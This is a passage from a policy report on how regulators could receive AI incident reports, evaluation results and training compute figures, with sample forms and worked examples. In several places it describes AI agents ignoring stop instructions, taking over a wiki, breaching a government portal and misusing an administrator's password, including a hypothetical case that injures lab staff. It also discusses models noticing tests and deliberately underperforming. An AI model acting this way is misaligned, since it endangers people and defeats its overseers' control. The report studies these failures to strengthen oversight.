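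The schema should also distinguish between reasons for leaving a field empty, because a blank could mean that the developer doesn't know, hasn't looked or won't tell. E2B(R3) has separate codes for information that is unknown, that the sender asked for but couldn't get, that nobody asked for, and that the sender has masked, for example to protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues use "known", "estimated" and "unknown" for dates and for the number of people affected. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI complained about missing "unknown" options. For AI incidents, "still investigating" and "withheld" would be worth adding, with a reason required for "withheld".

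Software can then check each report against simple rules. For example, the discovery date can't be later than the submission date, and a report that cites an injury as its legal basis can't list the harm as "none". These rules catch slips and contradictions, but a false report can pass all of them.

An E2B(R3) receiver sends back an acknowledgement showing whether each report loaded and, if not, why. An AI agency should send the same kind of acknowledgement but rarely reject a report. If its software rejects one an hour before a 72-hour deadline because of a badly formatted date, the developer may miss the deadline and the agency learns nothing. It's better to accept the report, flag the date and send a query.

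A form can stay short for each reporter by showing only the relevant fields. FLARE-AI first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which fields appear next. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material may be a crime. Any agency that accepts attachments from the public needs a similar check.

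### Identifiers for the company, the model and the event

Finance already has a good identifier for companies. The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code that points to an entry in a public register. It distinguishes a parent company from its subsidiaries, which matters because a developer may train a model in one company and sell it through another.

Models are harder to identify. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model and version, how the user reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and where the user was. Most forms in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. The name alone is often not enough, because a developer can change a model's weights, instructions or safeguards without renaming it. Models in internal use may have no public name, and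 the agents in the Hugging Face attack allegedly ran on experimental models.

The simplest solution is for each developer to give every model version its own label, never reuse a label, and send the agency a list of the labels. The developer should create a new label whenever it changes the weights or safeguards, so that an analyst can tell whether two incidents involved the same version. A label needn't reveal anything about how the model works.

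E2B(R3) has a method of identifying events that is worth copying. The first organization to transmit a case gives it a worldwide identification number, made up of a country code, the organization's name and a report number. Every later sender must keep that number, even if it adds its own reference. A regulator that receives the same case from a company and from another regulator can therefore spot the duplicate.

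An AI developer could assign a case number when it first reports an event, then use that number in every state and in the EU. Agencies could start without a treaty or a shared database by adding a field for the number to their forms. The Commission's high-risk draft has a space for listing other authorities that have already received a report and the law that required it, but no space specifically for a case number. If a victim reports the event separately, the agency should give that report its own number and link the two reports once it's confident that both describe the same event.

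The agency also has to decide what counts as one event. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field hasn't settled whether a recurring failure, or harm from one model in many places, is one incident or several. The EU Code allows providers to group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. This reduces paperwork but can hide how often a failure happens. A safer rule is to keep a separate record for each event and give events that seem to share a cause the same group number. Analysts could then count OpenAI's alleged losses of control either individually or by cause.

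### A vocabulary that can grow

In drug safety, the standard vocabulary is the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). It arranges more than 80,000 terms in five levels, so that reports describing the same problem in different words are grouped together. For example, "feeling queasy", a term at the most specific level, falls under the preferred term "nausea", then "nausea and vomiting symptoms", "gastrointestinal signs and symptoms", and finally "gastrointestinal disorders". An analyst can count reports at whichever level suits the question.

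E2B(R3) keeps the reporter's own words next to the MedDRA code, so that someone can correct the code later. It also records which version of MedDRA the sender used. MedDRA's maintainer updates it twice a year and marks obsolete terms as non-current instead of deleting them, so old reports stay readable.

AI has several competing vocabularies for classifying incidents and no organization that maintains a standard one. Some classify the cause of a failure and others the harm. The public AI Incident Database hosts several of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found that no one had applied any of them to the whole database. They argue that having several is acceptable because each covers a different aspect of an incident. That is right for research, but agencies that want to compare reports need to agree on at least one vocabulary for each aspect.

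A harm list alone would be a poor choice for frontier AI. In May, OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, and the company sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this doesn't fit neatly into the Code's categories of security breach or serious harm. It would probably go under "other" on a form that classified only harm. A separate list of behaviours could include "continued after an instruction to stop" or "acted outside its permitted environment". The wiki takeover and the Hugging Face attack might then share a code even though the harm was very different.

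Lists also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a vocabulary based on older technology would now put most incidents under "other", but their own template has a similar weakness. Its list of intended uses includes facial recognition, hiring and conversational AI but not agents that write code or operate computers, and its list of harms omits cyberattacks. An agency can use the share of reports marked "other" to judge when it needs new terms.

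At current volumes, a few dozen terms would probably be enough to classify incidents. Reasonable people classify the same incident differently, so the agency should keep the developer's classification and record its own next to it. The agency could then easily spot a developer that consistently chooses milder terms than its analysts do.

### Free text for what the lists miss

The form should have text boxes because new kinds of failure will not have codes yet and will appear first in written descriptions. But given only one large box, reporters are likely to mix observation, theory and legal defence.

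An incident report form should ask for what happened and the suspected cause in separate fields, so that the account of what happened remains valid if the developer abandons its first theory months later. The Commission's high-risk draft mistakenly asks for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause in one description. Sidhu and colleagues instead tell the reporter to describe what the system visibly did and leave causal explanations for a separate section. E2B(R3) likewise separates the case narrative from the reporter's and sender's comments.

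The form should also have a separate box for details that the developer considers confidential. The agency that receives the report can then share the rest with other agencies immediately, without an official first having to edit trade secrets out of the narrative.

### Follow-up reports

OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal. It later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of finishing its internal investigation first, according to Fischer and Presta. A form that companies can submit in stages removes that reason to wait.

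The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) offers a model for staged reporting. It requires financial firms to report major technology incidents on standardized templates, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A firm sends an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate one. The firm adds to the same template at each stage, starting with basic facts and ending with the root cause. It can also reclassify the incident as not major.

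An option to mark an incident as non-reportable makes early reporting less risky. A developer in New York or Illinois may have to file on a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong, and it needs a way to correct the report. The Commission's high-risk draft provides one with a status called "Final (Non-reportable incident)" and a box for the reasons. It also has a field for when the next report will arrive, which the agency can use to set a reminder. The general-purpose template, which frontier developers will use more often, seems weaker here. act legal remarks that one would expect it to have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

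Each follow-up should contain the whole record, as an E2B(R3) follow-up does. The agency's software can highlight the differences and keep every earlier version. If follow-ups contained only the changes, an analyst would have to piece together the current state of a case from partial corrections, and nobody could easily check what the agency knew when it made a decision.

### Changing the form, and sharing it

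The legal definitions will change and the form must change with them, so every record should include the schema version the reporter used. The agency can add an optional field or a new term without disturbing old records. Changing the meaning of an existing field is much more harmful, because a count across several years would then mix two different things without any sign of it.

Large changes tend to take longer than their designers expect. The International Council for Harmonisation finalized the E2B(R3) guide in 2012, but the EU didn't make the format compulsory until June 2022. Meanwhile, many organizations had to handle both E2B(R3) and its predecessor, using published rules to convert reports between them. An AI agency with a handful of developers could switch formats in months, but it would still need conversion rules for its old records.

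Several agencies can share a format even if their laws differ. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025 because banks had to report the same outage or cyberattack to many authorities in different ways. FIRE defines items in four groups: the report, the incident, its impact and its closure. Authorities can choose how much of FIRE to adopt, and some items are optional, but every authority that uses an item defines it the same way. The Board also published a machine-readable version.

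FLARE-AI addresses the same problem from the reporter's side. It produces a file in JSON-LD, a text format in which each label can link to a shared definition. The reporter can send this file to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues say FLARE-AI isn't a compliance tool and doesn't format reports for regulators such as the AI Office, but a state could still reuse its open-source code. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical legal definitions, so they could agree on a common core far more easily than the financial regulators could.

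### One incident, two records

Suppose a developer, Tessel, sells access to a frontier model called Wren 4. A customer uses Wren 4 agents to control laboratory ventilation. On 9 March 2027, staff in Sacramento tell an agent to stop saving energy. Instead, it uses an administrator's password to reverse their changes and keeps the ventilation low for 50 minutes. Two technicians need hospital treatment after breathing fumes.

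On 11 March the same thing happens in Lyon, where one technician is seriously ill. Tessel learns of both events from the customer on 12 March and cuts off the agents' access to the ventilation controls a day later. It files its reports on 15 March, still without knowing why the agents disobeyed.

The California report could look like this:

| Required item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 9 March 2027 |
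| Reasons it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model caused bodily injury |
| Short, plain description | An AI agent managing laboratory ventilation kept working after staff told it to stop. Two people needed hospital treatment |
| Internal use | No |

The initial EU report would contain more:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Start and end | 9 March to 11 March 2027 |
| Harm and victims | Fume inhalation; three technicians in Sacramento and Lyon |
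| Chain of events | Staff told the agents to stop; the agents reversed the staff's changes with an administrator's password; ventilation stayed low |
| Model | Wren 4 |
| Evidence | Agent logs from both sites and the customer's account |
| Response | Tessel cut off access to the ventilation controls on 13 March |
| Recommendation | Warn other operators whose Wren 4 agents control equipment |

An official reading the California record can't tell which model was involved, whether the danger is over, or that someone in Lyon was hurt two days later. The record also omits the use of a stolen password, perhaps the most worrying detail. But Tessel has supplied all four required items, and Cal OES has no power to compel more.

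The EU record is much better, but it doesn't show which version of Wren 4 the agents used. If Tessel updated the model on 10 March, the AI Office couldn't tell whether the update had failed to fix the fault or whether the Lyon agent was still running the old version. The EU record also omits whether Tessel uses the same model internally, which California's record includes.

Neither record contains the date Tessel learned of the events. Both reporting deadlines depend on when the developer found out, so neither agency can check from the form whether Tessel filed on time. The records also have no number in common. An official with both might guess from the date and the ventilation that they overlap, but a vaguer description would make even that difficult.

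### Short or rich

Existing forms vary widely in length. Longpre and colleagues found seven fields on one of OpenAI's forms and 53 on the form used by MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Reporters wanted simple forms, while recipients wanted more detail. Nobody has measured how the length of an AI incident form affects the number or quality of reports, so choosing a length depends partly on judgement and on experience in other domains.

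A short form is quicker to file and suits victims and users, who may know little more than what happened to them. It also gives a company's lawyers less to argue over while the incident is ongoing. A longer form preserves details that may otherwise be lost, such as logs and staff recollections. Getting those details in the first report matters more to Cal OES than to the AI Office, which can demand missing information later.

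The number of fields is a poor measure of the burden, however. Tessel could enter the model version, the discovery date and the places affected in a few minutes, while the single question of why its agents disobeyed might take weeks. The first report should therefore include every fact that a developer would normally have on the day it learns of an event, and leave out anything that requires an investigation. That leads to a form of about 16 fields:

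| Field | Permitted entry | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Schema version | Supplied by the form | Matches a published version |
| Report status | First, follow-up, final or withdrawn | Later reports need an existing event number |
| Event number | Created with the first report | Same number in every later report |
| Reporter | Name, contact and role | Contact details present |
| Company | Legal entity identifier | Exists in the public register |
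| Model version | Developer's own label | Appears on the developer's list |
| Start date | Date, marked known, estimated or unknown | Not after the discovery date |
| Discovery date | Date and time | Falls within the legal deadline |
| Still happening | Yes, no or unknown | "Yes" alerts the duty officer |
| Places affected | Country and state codes, or unknown | Codes exist |
| Harm so far | Terms from a list, including "none" | Consistent with the legal basis |
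| Legal basis | One or more of the events in the law | At least one chosen |
| Internal use | Yes or no | Answer present |
| Already public | Yes, no or soon | "Soon" alerts the duty officer |
| What the system did | Free text | Not empty |
| Action taken so far | Free text, or "none yet" | Not empty |

The form includes a field on publicity because organizations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that publicity was critical for setting priorities, yet only two of the surveyed forms had a field for it. Agency staff can collect causes, detailed logs and the number of people affected in the follow-up. Members of the public would complete only the fields for the reporter, the product, the approximate date and the description, and agency staff would fill in what they could of the rest.

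This form includes the four items that SB 53 requires, so California could adopt it without a new law. Cal OES would have to make the other fields optional for now. But if a developer left "model version" blank, Cal OES would see the omission and have reason to call the developer the same day.

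## Receiving evaluation results that can be checked

The facts in an incident report mostly make sense on their own, but an evaluation result depends on how the developer ran the test. Suppose that before releasing Wren 4, the imaginary developer Tessel tests whether the model can break into a company's network without human help. Tessel sends the agency a long PDF in which one line of a table gives the success rate as 0%.

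An analyst can't tell from that line whether Wren 4 is unable to carry out the attack, refused to try, or failed because the testers gave it a broken tool. A refusal is reassuring only until someone finds a way around the model's safeguards, and a broken tool means nobody has properly tested the model. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report evaluation results with the underlying code and data. An agency also needs a short, structured record of what the data are and which parts its staff should open first.

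### What must accompany a score

Tessel's result would be much more useful in this form:

| Field | Tessel's entry | What the bare 0% hid |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Wren 4, build 117; customers get the same build | Whether Tessel tested the model it sells |
| Safeguards | Off | Whether the model failed or refused |
| Tools and prompting | Command line, standard hacking software, eight hours per try, written hints | How hard the testers tried to make it succeed |
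| Attempts | 50 tasks, 10 tries at each | How small a risk the test could detect |
| Scoring method | Software checks whether the model copied a marked file; staff reviewed 60 tries | Whether partial break-ins counted |
| Uncertainty | True rate could be as high as 0.6% to 6% | That the true rate may not be zero |
| Transcripts | Tessel has kept all 500; 50 random ones attached | What the model actually did |
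| Signs of test awareness | In 35 tries the model remarked that the network looked artificial | Whether it might act differently on a real network |

The version label should match the one in the developer's incident reports. If a Wren 4 agent later ignores an instruction, an analyst can then look up how the same build behaved in testing. Public documents don't always allow this. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, refers to one model only as "Model 2". A company may have good reasons to keep a model's name from the public, but those reasons don't apply to the agency's copy.

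The agency needs two sets of results for dangerous capabilities. Tests with the safeguards off measure what the model can do, and tests with them on measure how well the safeguards work. The other test conditions matter as much as whether the safeguards are on, because a model with a command line and eight hours can do far more than the same model answering a single question.

Scoring can go wrong in simple ways. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer,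 more than 6% of the total, as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but judged that the report didn't establish it. A separate code for "no answer", like those in drug safety reports, would have made the mistake easy to see.

In the uncertainty field, a developer should report both random variation and how much its result changes under other reasonable methods of analysis. A confidence interval doesn't account for the analyst's choice of method. In November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

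Test awareness is the hardest field to fill in. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in normal use, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks that a scenario looks artificial, but they will miss cases where the model noticed and didn't write it down, so their count is a minimum. The count is more informative if the developer also compares the model's behaviour in runs with and without such remarks.

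### What 50 failures can prove

If a model has the same probability *p* of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test rules out a success rate at 95% confidence if that rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves possible:

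> Highest rate still possible = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 5.8% after 50 attempts without a success and 0.6% after 500. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives almost the same results.

Tessel could honestly report 0% in both cases, but the risk from a persistent attacker could be very different. If the true rate were 5.8%, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 95% chance of breaking in at least once. At 0.6%, the chance would be 26%. The number of test attempts therefore has to be a required field, and the agency should query any score that arrives without it.

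The total number of attempts isn't enough, because repeated tries at the same task are rarely independent. Tessel's 500 attempts were 10 tries at each of 50 tasks. If Wren 4 always fails a task that it failed once, the nine repeats add no information, and the 500 attempts count as only 50. The highest rate still possible is between 0.6% and 6%, depending on how independent the tries are, so the table gives a range. The form should ask separately for the number of tasks and the number of tries per task.

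Scoring errors can also change the result. If the software missed one successful break-in among 500 independent attempts, the upper limit would rise from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

An agency can use the same formula to decide how much testing to ask for. To rule out a rate of 1%, a developer needs 299 attempts without a success, and to rule out 0.1% it needs almost 3,000. Running that many attempts is practical for short questions but may not be for tasks that take a model eight hours each. For very rare failures in long tasks, the agency will have to rely partly on other evidence, such as the developer's monitoring of real use.

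Running more attempts doesn't correct a weak test. The 0.6% limit applies only to Wren 4 with the tools and hints it had, and the model might exceed that limit with better ones or if it deliberately underperformed in the test.

### What developers send now

Developers publish most of their evaluation results in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model. Each company chooses its own tests and layout, so an agency can't easily compare two cards or notice what one leaves out.

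In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compared OpenAI's system cards with the company's promises. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In the framework, OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in any major release since May, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of the law.

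OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, because OpenAI assessed Astra under the older framework and gave it the highest rating, "critical". But it is a poor answer for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's escaped agents had just demonstrated, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it, according to the Midas Project.

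An agency could find such gaps on the day a system card appears if it kept a list of the assessments each developer has promised and required an entry for each one with every new model. The developer could enter "not done" with a reason, or "assessed under another name" with a reference to the result.

The EU's Model Reports are closer to what an agency needs. Under the *Code of Practice* (2025), before signatories put a model on the market, they report to the AI Office on its risks, the assessments behind their conclusions and the safeguards. They must keep the report up to date, and in most cases must update it at least every six months for their most capable models. They may refer to information they have already sent instead of repeating it, and may cover several closely related models in one report. This saves work but makes exact version labels even more important.

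The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples are enough to reveal a tool that was broken in every attempt, but they have only about a one in ten chance of including an error that affects 2% of attempts. The AI Office should routinely ask for more when a result supports an important safety claim, and it should itself choose which attempts to see.

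California's summaries of internal-use risk are confidential, so outside watchdogs can't compare them with a company's promises the way the Midas Project did with the system cards. Cal OES has to do it. The office can't dictate what a summary contains, but it could publish an optional template with the eight fields above. A developer that already has the information for its Model Report could fill it in with little extra work.

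### What the public version leaves out

Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on which version an agency receives. The company published a redacted version of the 186-page report and let METR read a fuller one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend, were unlikely, as of July, to cause catastrophic harm.

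The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that it monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

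This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. The examples were enough to change the reviewers' view of the monitoring, without interviews or access to Anthropic's systems. A regulator with the same document and competent staff could have noticed the same weakness, but one working from the published version would have been too optimistic.

A second section of the report shows that the wording of a conclusion can mislead even when the number behind it is sound. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

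METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An official who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" might have concluded there was still plenty of time. When a developer compares a result with a threshold, the agency should require it to give the estimate and its range as numbers, along with any reasons it has for thinking the estimate too high or too low.

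An agency should therefore ask for the fullest version of any risk report, marked to show which passages the developer removed from the public version. Analysts could then see which passages outside critics have not been able to examine. Some of these will contain dangerous details and need stronger protection than the rest of the report.

### Formats that software can read

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation and verification. It calls for evidence that countries can compare and review. Several existing tools would help, but each covers only part of what a regulator needs.

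The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, released free testing software called Inspect in 2024. For each evaluation, Inspect writes a log of the task, the model's name and settings, every message and tool call, the score for each attempt and any errors. An agency can open the log in a free viewer or process it with its own software. The agency can count the attempts, score them again by a stricter rule, or search for the model's remarks about being tested. METR and Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates frontier models, have adopted Inspect.

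Inspect logs have limits as evidence. The model name in a log is whatever the tester typed, and no standard field shows whether the safeguards were on. A developer could also run a test five times and send only the most favourable log, so the agency should ask for a list of all the runs. A developer with its own testing software may have no Inspect logs to send.

A shared schema keeps an agency from depending on one testing tool. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of AI evaluation researchers, released one called Every Eval Ever in early 2026. It puts results from Inspect and other tools into a common format, with fields for who ran the test, which model they used and how they configured it. Its main purpose is to collect public benchmark results, so an agency would have to add fields for safeguards and test awareness.

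STREAM, published in August 2025, is a standard for reports that people read, not a data format. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It specifies what a developer should explain about an evaluation, including how the test relates to a real threat, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how they scored the answers and how well humans did on the same tasks. The first version covers only chemical and biological tests, but most of its questions apply equally well to cyberattack tests. It comes with a three-page template.

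| Tool | What it provides | State and adoption | Main gap for an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect logs | A full record of every attempt | Mature; a government institute and independent evaluators use it | Covers only tests run in Inspect |
| Every Eval Ever | One format for results from many tools | New; mainly for researchers | No fields designed for regulators |
| STREAM | A list of what to explain, with a template | First version; voluntary | Software can't check the answers |

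Neither the EU Code nor the three American laws require any of these. The Illinois rule on machine-readable risk summaries doesn't specify a schema, so two companies could comply with files that no program can compare, as happened with swap data.

The tools work better together. The agency could base its short record on a shared schema, take the questions for the written explanation from STREAM, and ask for Inspect logs or their equivalent when a result is important or surprising. With so few frontier models to track, analysts could begin with a spreadsheet of the eight fields. They should settle the fields' names and meanings before the first results arrive, because a developer can rarely reconstruct a missing detail about a test it ran a year ago.

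### Assessors inside the company

Even complete records show only the tests that a developer chose to run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Some of the most serious risks come from a company's own use of a model before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. External evaluators can study these risks only by working inside the company.

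Anthropic announced such an arrangement in October 2026. Six people from METR received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

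Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident examiners in large banks, which makes it sound somewhat stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator, have legal powers and report everything to their agency, while METR is a nonprofit that works inside Anthropic by agreement.

The arrangement has already produced an unusually detailed assessment, with estimates that no outsider could have made from a system card. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent more than eleven weeks at the company, ending in late October. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

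Yet Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The lighter October review had appeared without redactions, even though Anthropic had the right to veto it. Deeper access lets an assessor report more, but it also exposes more that the company wants to keep secret, so readers have to take more of the conclusion on trust.

OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

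Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control. They can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless the company formally confirms it or they can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

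Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a handful of models, their unedited reasoning and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. California's confidential summaries are meant to include those models, so the public can't use Transluce's report to check what OpenAI tells the state about them.

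In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilots are still worth having, since no law required OpenAI to start them.

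The main weakness for a receiving agency is that neither programme provides for sending the full findings to a government. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The AI Office could request the report using its powers to demand information from the company. Cal OES has no such power, but it could invite developers to state in each summary whether an outside assessor examined the models, what access they refused the assessor and what they redacted.

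Companies would have little reason to decline, because the assessors have already negotiated the right to publish much of this. Transluce will record its working conditions using AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. An agency could ask every assessor for the same document and give less weight to a reassuring report from an assessor who saw only what the company selected.

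## Receiving and checking training compute figures

Regulators mainly use a compute figure to determine whether a law covers a model and its developer. Unlike an evaluation result, the figure provides little information about how the model behaves.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is a rate, so a disclosure form has to distinguish the total from the rate.

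### What the thresholds count

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in California and New York is 10^26 FLOP.

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, a long run in which the model learns to predict text from a huge dataset. Fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning usually follow. SB 53 counts the compute used in these later stages and in any other material changes the developer makes, but it has no rules for calculating the total.

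The EU has much more detailed rules. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks model providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including their own further training after release. If a developer generates 100 private samples with another model and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing used to generate all 100. It can leave out computing used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating synthetic data that anyone can download.

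A developer can also leave out the compute used to train a "teacher" model, whose outputs it uses to train another model. This technique, called distillation, can give a small model much of the ability of a teacher that took a lot of compute to train, while the small model's own compute figure stays low. An agency should ask whether the developer used a teacher, even if the law doesn't count the teacher's compute.

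Experts disagree about some of these rules. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends excluding the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which model produced the data. The study acknowledges that the AI Act's recitals favour including this compute. A developer could honestly calculate two totals for the same model, so the agency needs to know which rule the developer followed.

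### One model, two estimates

Suppose Tessel's Wren 4 has 400 billion parameters (its weights), and Tessel pretrains it on 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. One way to estimate the compute starts from the model's architecture. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, which makes six:

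> 6 × 4×10^11 parameters × 3×10^13 tokens = 7.2×10^25 FLOP

The other way starts from the hardware. Tessel used 30,000 chips for 70 days, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Tessel's averaged 40% of their maximum:

> 30,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 40% × 70 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP

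After pretraining, Tessel spends another 4×10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This brings the total to about 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which makes Wren 4 a frontier model in California and New York. Pretraining alone would have left it more than a quarter below their threshold. Wren 4 had already passed the EU's threshold on the tenth day of pretraining.

Real estimates rarely agree so well. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues show that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Each method has inputs that can change the result a great deal:

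- **Utilisation.** Large language models typically achieve 20% to 60% of the chips' maximum speed. Wren 4's pretraining would come to 3.6×10^25 FLOP at 20% and 1.1×10^26 at 60%.
- **Number format.** Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The EU counts every operation equally, so an analyst has to know which maximum speed applies.
- **Active parameters.** Some models use only part of their network for each token. If Wren 4 used a quarter of its parameters at a time, the architecture estimate would fall to 1.8×10^25.

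The factor of six is an approximation, because it ignores some of the extra computation that long texts require. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25. An agency can ignore a gap of that size unless the model is very close to a threshold.

### How the EU receives a figure

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts. Tessel would have to notify the Commission based on its plans. A company whose plans stay below the threshold must keep counting the compute it uses, because later training could take the model over it.

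The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how the provider reached it. Providers submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They can use any estimation method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

That margin hardly matters for Wren 4 in the EU, where the model's training compute is eleven times the threshold. But Tessel could meet the EU's standard of accuracy and still leave a US state agency unable to tell whether its law covers the model, because 30% either way gives a range from 7.8×10^25 to 1.5×10^26, which spans the state threshold.

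A provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite its size. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Before training, the provider can offer only forecasts. Erben and colleagues suggest three submissions: one when the provider commits its computing resources, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

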